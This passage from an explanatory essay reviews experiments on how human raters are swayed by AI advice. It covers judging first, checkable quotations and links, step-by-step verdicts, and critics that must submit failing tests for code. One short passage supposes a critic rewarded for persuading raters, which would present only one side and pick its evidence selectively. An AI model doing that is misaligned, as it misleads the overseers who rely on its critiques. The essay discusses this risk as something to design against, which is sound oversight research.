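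The 199 people in the analysis each used two of the designs. When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% in the comparison group, and followed the AI's wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64%. Forcing helped, but people still scored far below the 49% they would have scored with no AI.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result is evidence for making people pause and only indirect evidence for recording a judgment first. People did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but over all the questions they found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's suggestion.

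In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan randomly divided 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three groups of 80. One group recorded a judgment before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. After Yan excluded people who failed an attention check or rushed, 72 remained in the judge-first group and 76 in the advice-first group.

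Each participant read 12 classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of a panel of seven experts, so a random guess would be right one time in sixteen. The AI recommendation was wrong in six of the 12 scenarios, and participants didn't know which. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The wrong recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

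When the recommendation was wrong, the judge-first group answered correctly 53.5% of the time and the advice-first group 37.3%. The judge-first group copied both parts of the wrong recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the advice-first group. The judge-first group did about as well as the group without AI, while the advice-first group did worse. Judging first seems to have protected people from most of the harm of bad advice.

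Yan points out that the two groups differed in more than the order of events. People who judged first had to produce and commit to their own answer, while the advice-first group got a prompt to reread the scenario before their final answer. Any of these differences could have contributed. Yan also did not preregister the analysis, and everyone saw the scenarios in the same order.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, got a less encouraging result. They asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability that each of three defendants was guilty as high, medium or low, based on witness testimony and with the help of a fictitious AI. The AI's assessment was right in the first two cases and contradicted the testimony in the third. One group of 76 people saw the assessment first and had to confirm or modify it before giving their own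 judgment. The other 74 gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment and confirming or modifying it.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment: 10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first. Agudo and colleagues considered this difference too small to analyse further. The change in accuracy is more informative. In the judge-first group, 66.2% got the third case right before seeing the wrong assessment, but only 43.2% did after seeing it and confirming or modifying it. In the group that saw the AI first, 34.2% were right at that step, which is not significantly lower than in the judge-first group.

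The group's accuracy could fall this far, even though few people accepted the AI's answer, because many chose the middle option. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer and 10 with the AI's, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". A rater who scores outputs out of ten could similarly lower an 8 to a 6 without believing the critic's claim, and a count of raters who adopt the critic's verdict would leave that rater out.

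A larger second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, had a similar outcome. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100, and those who did so before seeing a wrong AI assessment gave ratings closer to the testimony than those who saw the assessment first. When the testimony pointed to innocence, for example, the average ratings were 18 and 28, respectively. But 21.1% of the judge-first group later accepted at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24.2% of the other group. The two groups were also almost equally accurate when they confirmed or modified the wrong assessments.

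It isn't clear why the protection lasted in Yan's experiment and disappeared in this one. Yan's participants had recorded a reason along with their answer, which may have made them less likely to abandon it. Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, so their last decision started from the AI's answer instead of their own. If the second explanation is right, a rating form should show the rater's first score next to the critique and ask whether to keep that score, rather than start from the critic's score.

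Because a wrong assessment can spoil a good first judgment, Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should make the decision, the AI should give a second opinion that warns of possible mistakes, and a third party should examine any disagreements.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three other forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. Judging first usually makes people better at resisting bad advice, but the size of the effect varies a lot, and some people still drop a correct answer after reading a wrong one.

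### Openness to right advice

Judging first could also make raters resist correct advice, but this effect looked small in Yan's experiment. When the recommendation was right, the judge-first group answered correctly 65.2% of the time and the advice-first group 66.2%.

Yan also recorded how people in the judge-first group changed their answers. After right advice, 19.5% of answers went from wrong to right, and after wrong advice, 10.3% went from right to wrong. These figures give a rough range for the group's unaided accuracy. With right advice, 65.2% of final answers were correct, and subtracting the 19.5% shows that at least 45.7% were correct from the start. With wrong advice, 53.5% of final answers were correct, and adding the 10.3% shows that at most 63.8% were correct from the start. Each scenario had right advice for about half the group and wrong advice for the rest, so starting accuracy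 should be about the same in both cases, somewhere between 46% and 64%. For these figures to fit together, people must also have made a fair number of changes against the advice, which suggests that many of their answers were unstable.

Experienced professionals can be much harder to persuade to change their judgments. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI tool gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

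The eight radiologists who judged first made 10,560 decisions and revised 70 of them. They changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI's flags, though the AI was usually right in such cases. It was correct on 94% of findings, while the radiologists' final diagnoses were correct on 90% and matched the AI on 89%. Each finding is either present or absent, so either the AI or the radiologist was right in each disagreement. For the AI to be 4 points more accurate overall, it must have been right in about two-thirds of the 11% of findings where they disagreed. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of another panel of radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so the real figure could be different. Still, these radiologists would probably have done better to change their minds more often.

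The radiologists who saw the AI's output straight away were influenced by it more, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to agree with each other, this group was correct 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The standard errors range from 1 to 4 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

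There is clearer evidence that the flags themselves acted as anchors. The AI flagged findings it rated at 60% but not those it rated at 59%, although the evidence for them was almost the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 20% of the findings rated just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while radiologists who judged first reported 25% and 40%. The flags had more influence on those who saw the output first, mainly for findings that were not critical to the animal's health. The two groups reported nearly the same share of flagged critical findings, 67% and 65%.

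This experiment did not clearly show that judging first helps people notice what the AI misses. The radiologists who judged first reported 8% of the findings that the AI had not flagged, and the others reported 7%, which is not a significant difference.

People who are more confident in their first answer are less likely to switch to an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 trials in which 27 people first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1 out of 5, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5. This is partly sensible, since people who are sure of an answer are often right. But the link remained after the researchers controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so people who were confident in a wrong answer were less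 likely to accept a correction.

Recording confidence helps the developer find raters who are confident, wrong and unwilling to change their judgment. It is a less reliable guide to which answers are correct. Yan's participants were overconfident in every group. When the advice was wrong, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 points among those who judged first and by 32 points among those who saw the advice first.

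### The break-even error rate

Judging first is worthwhile when the critic's error rate is above L / (L + G), the break-even rate from the earlier invented example.

In Yan's experiment, judging first scored 16.2 points higher than seeing the recommendation first when the recommendation was wrong (G, 53.5% vs. 37.3%) and 1.0 point lower when it was right (L, 65.2% vs. 66.2%). The two orders would therefore score the same with an adviser that is wrong about 6% of the time (1.0 / 17.2). If the adviser is wrong 20% of the time, judging first would score 0.8 × 65.2 + 0.2 × 53.5 = 62.9%, and seeing the advice first would score 0.8 × 66.2 + 0.2 × 37.3 = 60.4%. If it is wrong 5% of the time, judging first would score 64.6% and seeing the advice first 64.8%.

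The 6% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a loss of just one point. Yan's main statistical model, which adjusts for pretest scores, estimates an odds ratio of 0.82 for judging first when the advice is right (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). A ratio below 1 means that judging first lowered the odds of a correct answer. Starting from the advice-first group's 66.2%, a ratio of 0.82 is a loss of about 4.5 points, which would raise the break-even rate to about 22%. At the lower end of the interval, the loss is about 12 points and the break-even rate about 43%. At the upper end, judging first helps even when the advice is right, so it is better at any error rate. These conversions are approximate, but the range is too wide to tell whether judging first is worthwhile with a critic that is wrong on, say, 10% of outputs.

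The same calculation is possible for the other two experiments. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy when the AI was right, but it can be calculated from their other figures. With forcing, people were right 57% of the time overall and 27% of the time on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, so they must have been right about 67% of the time on the rest. Without forcing, that figure is 72%.

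| Experiment | Accuracy when the adviser is right: advice first / judging first | Accuracy when the adviser is wrong: advice first / judging first | Break-even error rate | Adviser's error rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 66.2% / 65.2% | 37.3% / 53.5% | 6% | 50% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 72% / 67% | 8% / 27% | 21% | 25% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 96% / 94% | 62% / 66% | 33% | 6% |

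The row for Buçinca and colleagues combines all three forcing designs, in only one of which people judged first. The accuracy figures for Fogliato and colleagues cover only the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, while the 6% covers all findings.

These figures help explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Yan's adviser was wrong half the time, far above the break-even rate, and judging first was clearly better. Buçinca and colleagues' AI was wrong about as often as the break-even rate, and forcing made no difference overall. Fogliato and colleagues' AI was wrong much less often than the break-even rate, and the radiologists who saw its output first were slightly more accurate (91% versus 90%). If experimenters make the adviser wrong half the time to get enough data on bad advice, judging first will look better than it would be with a good critic.

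Judging first also has to be more accurate than accepting every recommendation. On Yan's figures, accepting them all would be more accurate until the adviser was wrong about 39% of the time. The raters were trainee teachers with a hard task, choosing among sixteen combinations, and expert raters who can test the output should do better. But for raters at the trainees' level, whether they should overrule the critic at all matters more than whether they judge before seeing its recommendation.

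### Fingerprint examiners and limits on revision

Forensic scientists have developed a stricter version of judging first. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later concluded that after the examiners found some real similarities, they began to see further features in the unclear print because Mayfield's print had them.

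Linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, is meant to prevent this kind of backward reasoning. The examiner first studies only the mark from the crime scene, documents its features, and records a level of confidence in them before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the notes afterwards, but the procedure limits and records these revisions. A judge-first protocol for raters usually has no such limit, so a rater can abandon a confident and correct judgment as easily as a tentative one.

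There is good evidence of the bias. In 2006, Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in past casework, and said they were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Four of the five changed their conclusion. But the experiment had only five participants, and it tested the effect of misleading background information, not whether recording a judgment first reduces that effect.

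There is much less evidence that the procedure makes examiners more accurate. In a 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the print they would compare it with. In about 90% of the cases where examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Many of these changes may have been legitimate, since a clear print can show an examiner what to look for in a smudged one. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features at that stage. Recording the first analysis did not prevent the error, but a reviewer could have used that record to find it.

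A developer could apply the same idea by requiring raters to give a specific reason before changing a score they were at least 90% sure of. The rater who had written that the function returns 6 for n = 3 would then need to explain what was wrong with that test. But limits on revision also stop raters from accepting good critiques. A limit would not have helped Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, who revised less than 1% of their decisions without one. Limits make more sense for raters like Agudo and colleagues' participants, who gave up correct judgments too easily.

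### Time and patience

Fogliato and colleagues found that judging first took no longer, even though the rater has to work through the output without the critic's help and then read the critique as well. In their experiment, the two groups' median times per image were 152 and 139 seconds, and their averages were 189 and 191 seconds. The paper's wording leaves unclear which figure belongs to which group, but the differences are well within the margin of error. One reason is that the radiologists who judged first often spent little time looking at the AI's output afterwards, which saved time but meant ignoring advice that was usually right.

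In Yan's experiment, the advice-first group took somewhat longer, but it also had an extra step in which participants reread the scenario. This comparison provides little evidence about raters who have a quota to meet.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen and some without. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering were faster than those in the other conditions, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong. Swaroop and colleagues did not find these differences without time pressure. Paid raters often work against the clock, so judging first probably slows them down, but it probably also prevents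 more over-reliance than it would without time pressure.

The extra time can easily cancel out the gain in accuracy. With Yan's figures and an adviser that is wrong 20% of the time, judging first raises accuracy from 60.4% to 62.9%, which gives about 4% more correct labels from the same number of ratings. If each rating takes more than 4% longer, correct labels per rater-hour fall. On a ten-minute task, that is 24 seconds, barely enough to write down a verdict and a reason. With an adviser that is wrong half the time, the rater could take about 15% longer before losing the advantage.

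Raters may also dislike recording their own judgment first. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Average ratings for the forcing designs were only slightly lower than for seeing the AI's suggestion at once (3.62 compared with 3.78 out of 5), and the difference was not significant, but people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The dislike was clearer among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, who also benefited most. Forcing cut their rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant drop. If a developer lets raters choose their own protocol, those who would benefit most from recording their judgment first could therefore be the ones who skip it.

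In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who judged first also found the AI useful less often, on 17% of images compared with 36% for those who saw its output immediately. The gap was less than 10 points for the first five images and as large as 30 points for the last five. The radiologists who judged first may have been paying less and less attention to the AI, which would make the protocol steadily worse at passing on good advice.

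Short experiments can't show where such a trend ends. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Buçinca and colleagues' participants took about 15 minutes on average, while a paid rater might follow the protocol for months. After a few hundred outputs, a rater who knows that a critique is coming could start to enter a quick guess as the first judgment and rely on the critic to assess the output. The developer would still have two labels for each output, but the first would be of little use. The developer could detect this by occasionally withholding the critique and by checking first judgments against known verdicts.

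A better-designed question might keep the first judgment short without making it careless. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready to use. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, and others did both or neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, and participants found the what-if question more helpful even though it worked less well. Participants saw AI output before making any judgment, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for raters. But a rater who has to write down what a function assumes about its input would have to think about negative numbers before reading the critic's comments on the range.

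## Critiques that cite evidence the rater can check

Raters who have recorded their own judgment still have to decide what to do when a critique contradicts it. If the critique cites no evidence, they can do little more than guess whether they or the critic is more reliable. Evidence can help, but only if it is checkable, meaning that confirming it takes the rater less work than judging the output afresh.

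Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their maze example, if the AI's answer is only that a path leads to the exit, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, such as by listing the features that influenced it most. Such an explanation can be accurate without showing whether the answer is right.

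Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. Hindsight may have influenced the sorting, since the results were already known. One of the five is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people may have simply deferred to the model whenever they didn't know the answer.

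Checking also has to settle enough cases to save the rater time. Suppose judging a program from scratch takes 10 minutes and checking the critic's evidence takes 1. If the evidence proves a serious flaw in 30% of programs, the rater can stop there for those programs, and the average time falls to 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes. If it does so in only 5%, the average rises to 10.5 minutes. Checking saves time only when the share of cases it settles is larger than the checking time divided by the judging time, here 10%. The share it settles can't exceed the share of programs that are flawed, because evidence of a flaw can't show that a program is sound.

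A drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze is unsolvable, because another path may exist. Likewise, refuting the critic's false claim about the range doesn't show that the function is sound.

### Quotations, links and marked lines

Critics can cite several kinds of evidence, and each leaves something open.

| Evidence | What the rater can confirm quickly | What remains open |
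|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage | What the source says on the point, if the quotation is genuine | Whether the passage bears on the claim, whether its context changes the meaning, whether the source is reliable |
| Linked source | What the passage means in context, and whether the same source disagrees elsewhere | Whether the source is reliable, and whether others disagree |
| Marked line of code | What the critic objects to, and whether the line matches its description | Whether the line is wrong, which may depend on code elsewhere, and whether unmarked lines have flaws |

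Suppose the critic supports its false claim about the range by quoting the user's request for the numbers "from 1 to n" and marking the expression `n + 1`. Both pieces of evidence are accurate, and together they look like proof of an error, but neither shows that `range` excludes its end point. A link to the Python documentation would show that the critic is wrong. The same kinds of evidence are enough if the critic instead quotes the request to raise an error for negative numbers and marks the one-line body, because the rater can see that the function contains no such check.

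Fok and Weld make a similar comparison with highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Einstein's birthplace answers where he was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't prove that the review is positive, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible.

A program can check that quotations are genuine so the rater doesn't have to. In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues used such a check to reject any output from the assistant whose quotations did not match the text of the web pages it had found. They still warned raters that the evidence might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant", since a quotation can match its source and still have these problems. A critic could also support a false claim using only genuine quotations by leaving out the passages that contradict it.

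### Whether raters open the evidence

Checkable evidence protects raters only if they check it, and many don't follow links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight two-choice factual questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly. Some of the AI's answers came with three links to web pages, most of them accurate. People clicked a link in about a quarter of the tasks that had links, and 189 of the 308 never clicked one.

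When the AI gave a bare answer, adding links raised people's accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8% on the questions the AI got wrong and from 67.2% to 73.4% on those it got right. On the questions it got wrong, people who clicked a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who click and people who don't.

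Citations can also raise trust when they are irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate its answers. Some answers had citations chosen at random from those for other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations raised trust more. They checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%). A rater may therefore take a critic's citation as a sign of care without checking it.

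People look at evidence much more often when it is on the same screen as the task. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess. Each came with an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents that opened with a click inside the task window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants had to either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research, and they used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong.

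The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much of this discernment came from the evidence. It does show that people can check less when they are given an explanation. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict and certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups who also got a written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations pointed to specific parts of the documents.

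Raters may also read the evidence but weigh it badly. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was respectable. The researchers warn that quotations selected or taken out of context to support one side could be very persuasive, especially if the documents are longer or more complex than the ones in their study.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

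Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of what to show raters. Their raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Their assistant, a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Its confidence was the share of repeated attempts that reached the same verdict.

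A sample in the paper, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, shows why it matters which of these parts a rater sees. The assistant reasons that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. But a passage it quotes says that fresh strawberries generally contain between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams. The verdict of "accurate" is still reasonable, but a rater who reads only the reasoning would see the favourable figure and miss the quoted range, which starts at an eighth of the daily need.

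The researchers formed ten groups of about 72 raters each, one of which had no help. The others saw different parts of the assistant's work, such as only the search results, the search results with the selected quotations, or various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Another group saw two opposing cases for each sentence and did no better than the raters without help. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, because its verdicts on the rest were more accurate than the raters'. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences.

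| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the raters without help, but the appendix gives 67.3%. Only the appendix figure is consistent with the weighted average of the results for sentences the assistant got right and wrong (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4).

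Search results with quotations were the only format that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts helped most when the assistant was right, but raters did worse than guessing when it was wrong. Verdicts shown with a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate when the assistant was wrong. Bare verdicts lowered accuracy too, but not significantly. Raters who saw only the search results did about as well as those without help, and may have ignored the results.

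Kim and colleagues found the same tradeoff. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had links raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.9% when the AI was right and lowered it from 31.8% to 23.1% when the AI was wrong.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raises raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the assistant is right and lowers it by about 19 when it is wrong. Quotations alone are therefore more accurate if the assistant is wrong more than about 26% of the time (6.7 / 25.7). Showing verdicts would be the most accurate choice only in a narrow band around 25%, because at lower error rates the developer could do better by accepting every verdict without raters. If the assistant were wrong 20% of the time, for example, raters who saw its verdicts would score 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 45 = 77.8%, while accepting every verdict would score 80%. This assumes that the accuracies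 in the table would hold at other error rates, although raters would probably do better on easier sentences whatever they saw.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm of verdicts. Jain and colleagues compared each of nine formats with no assistance, and the result for quotations (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. They also ran versions in which raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. Raters with quotations then scored 72.4% and raters without help 68.9%, which is not a significant difference. The harm from reasoning and verdicts was large and reappeared among the raters who could earn a bonus.

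Jain and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in their finding that quotations did no harm when the assistant was wrong. They counted the assistant as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, but its quotations might still have been accurate and useful, since an assistant can find the right page and misread it. Raters who did well in those cases may have relied on good evidence rather than resisting bad evidence. To test whether quotations protect raters from a misleading critic, researchers would need to show raters genuine quotations selected to support the wrong answer.

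### Practised raters

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues opened the task to their whole pool, including people who had taken part before. About 471 raters joined each of four groups. Raters without help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3%. They were about as accurate as less practised raters had been with quotations.

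Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, while showing reasoning and verdicts without confidence had no significant effect.

Practice is the likely reason, but the experiment can't prove it. Raters chose whether to return, so the better ones may have stayed. Some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and some may have learned where to look from the assistant's earlier searches. Whatever the cause, a format that worked in a pilot may stop working as raters gain experience, so a developer would need to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones.

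Showing raters everything reduced accuracy more when the researchers combined ratings by majority vote. They report voting results for the full set, using the assistant's own verdicts for the 1,638 easier sentences, but subtracting those gives the accuracy on the hard ones. Voting raised unassisted raters from 74.1% to about 78%, while raters who saw verdicts and confidence stayed at about 69%. Voting corrects scattered mistakes, so these raters were probably making the same ones. The gap between the two groups grew from 4 points for individual raters to about 9 points in the combined labels, which are the ones a developer would use. Raters with quotations reached about 80% after voting, so the quotations don't seem to have led them into shared mistakes.

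### Seeing the AI's intermediate steps

Reasoning might mislead people less if they could inspect each step. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer et al., 2025) tested this with 233 people and ten claims. An AI had split each claim into three smaller facts and found Wikipedia documents for each. Participants read the documents and recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, which was right on seven of the ten claims. The table averages the paper's reported accuracy for each claim.

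| Group | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Same, but also saw the AI's answer to each step | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Judged each step, then saw the AI's verdict and steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Same, but also rated how useful each document was | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Seeing the AI's steps made people easier to mislead. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who had started out right kept their answer 73% of the time if they saw only the verdict and 47% of the time if they also saw the steps.

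People who worked through the steps themselves kept their correct answers 65% of the time, so doing the work removed most of the harm of seeing the AI's steps. But they agreed with the AI less often when it was right, and they were no more accurate than people who judged the claim as a whole and saw only a verdict. The results varied a lot between the three claims the AI got wrong. Working through the steps raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on a claim about a moth, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on a claim about the Orient Express.

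Results for one true claim, about a Wampanoag chief who served in the US Navy, show a drawback of judging a claim step by step. The documents weren't sufficient to settle one of its three steps. Among people who judged the claim as a whole, 80% of those who then saw only a verdict got it right, as did 63% of those who also saw the AI's steps. In the two groups that judged each step, only 50% and 54% did. People who have to answer a question that the evidence can't settle may count the missing evidence against the claim. A rater who has to check each of a critic's points could make the same mistake with an output that is sound but hard to verify.

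Rating each document was meant to make people read more carefully, but the group that did it had the lowest accuracy of the four. It also reported significantly more mental effort than the others and more frustration than the first group. He and colleagues suggest that the added mental load may have outweighed the benefits of working through the steps.

### Withholding the verdict

These experiments suggest that assistants should show raters the evidence and withhold both the verdict and the argument for it. This rule is hard to apply to critics because a critique is itself a verdict. For example, pointing out that the range runs one number too far also tells the rater that the function is wrong.

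Removing the critic's words would not hide its opinion, because a critic usually comments only where it suspects a flaw. If it marked `n + 1` and wrote nothing, the rater would still know where it thought the mistake was. In Jain and colleagues' study, by contrast, raters saw quotations for every sentence, accurate or not, so the presence of quotations did not reveal the assistant's view.

A critic could avoid this by supplying reference material for every output. For each program, it might show the relevant parts of the user's request and the documentation for each function the code calls. The rater of the summing function would then see that `range` leaves out its end point, without being told that the code is wrong. This would work for a short function, but in a change of two thousand lines the rater would have to search through a great deal of documentation and would lose the critic's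 main advantage, that it points to the few places worth checking.

A less drastic option is for the critic to state the suspected flaw in one sentence and attach the evidence, but leave out its argument, recommended score and confidence. This removes most of what makes the claim persuasive. Two experiments support this option. Jain and colleagues found that bare verdicts did less harm than verdicts backed by reasoning or confidence, and He and colleagues found that people who saw a bare verdict were more accurate than those who also saw the steps behind it. Warren and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because explanations tied closely to documents on the screen did not increase over-reliance. All three experiments were about fact-checking, and people might respond differently to a critic of code or essays.

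The order in which raters see the material can also help. The first group in He and colleagues' experiment read the evidence and recorded a judgment before seeing a bare verdict. An independent-first protocol for critiques would likewise give the rater the request and the documentation from the start, and the critic's claims after the rater records a score.

None of these designs prevents the critic from choosing its evidence selectively. Jain and colleagues trained their assistant to search for information on both sides of each claim, but a critic rewarded for persuading raters would have a reason to present only one side. Its developer could require it to quote the strongest passage against its own claim, and occasionally have someone check whether a stronger one existed. Raters could also wait to lower a score until they have confirmed the cited evidence or, for code, seen the program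 fail.

### Time per rating

Every form of assistance slowed Jain and colleagues' raters. They took longest with search results alone, perhaps because they read the results carefully when they had nothing else. They also took much longer with quotations than with no assistance, possibly because they opened the linked pages. Showing confidence seemed to add time too.

Quotations raised accuracy on the hard sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, which is 9% more correct labels from the same number of ratings, but the extra time raters took probably more than cancelled this gain. In a repeat with a larger group, raters given quotations completed 14.8 ratings an hour and were right on 75.1% of the hard sentences, or about 11 correct labels per rater-hour. Raters without help completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave, but this is not a fair comparison because most of those sentences were easier.

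In Kim and colleagues' data, adding links to bare answers raised accuracy from 44.5% to 52.6%, averaged over questions that the AI got right and wrong, but also raised time per question from 0.97 to 1.32 minutes. That works out to about 27 correct answers an hour without links and 24 with them. When people had links, they took 2.11 minutes on tasks in which they clicked and 1.08 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) also found that checking evidence took longer. People took 2.5 minutes per claim to read retrieved passages and 1.0 minute to read ChatGPT's explanation, with about the same accuracy.

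## Critiques that must reproduce the failure

For code, and for anything else that a computer can check, a developer can demand stronger evidence than a quotation or a link. The critic must supply something that fails when run, such as an input that crashes the program, or a test that the program does not pass. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The protocol could work like this:

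1. The critic states the suspected flaw and submits a test that should fail if the flaw is real.
2. The rating software runs the test on a clean copy of the program. If the test passes, the software drops the claim and the rater never sees it.
3. If the test fails, the rater sees the input, the actual result and the expected result, and decides whether the expected result is what the user asked for.

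The second step matters most for anchoring, because a rater can't anchor on a claim that never appears on the screen.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Saunders and colleagues tested their critics on summaries and on some synthetic tasks, which they chose so that judging a critique would be easier than judging the answer. In one task, a model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and its correct value. In their example, the model's answer to 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, and the critique says that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A rater can confirm this by adding the 5 and the 9 in that column to get 14 and checking that nothing carries over from the column to its right, where both digits are 0. The rater checks only two columns, but would have to add all six to find the mistake without the critique.

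The gap can be much larger in 3-SAT, a logic task. A formula has many clauses of three conditions each, and the model has to set every variable to true or false so that at least one condition holds in each clause. A critique identifies a clause in which none holds. In the published example, the clause requires g to be false, f to be true, or a to be true, but the model has set g to true and the other two to false. A rater can confirm the failure by looking up three values, however long the formula is, while confirming that an answer is right means checking every clause.

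A critique saves the rater less work when the evidence is a long text. In another task, a model answers several questions about a passage, and the critique names a wrong answer and the right one. The rater has to check only one question but still has to read the passage.

Code is often closer to the logic task. Running a small test usually takes seconds, while McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent about fifty minutes on a critique. The rater still has to decide whether the test's expected result is right.

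### A test that passes and a test that is wrong

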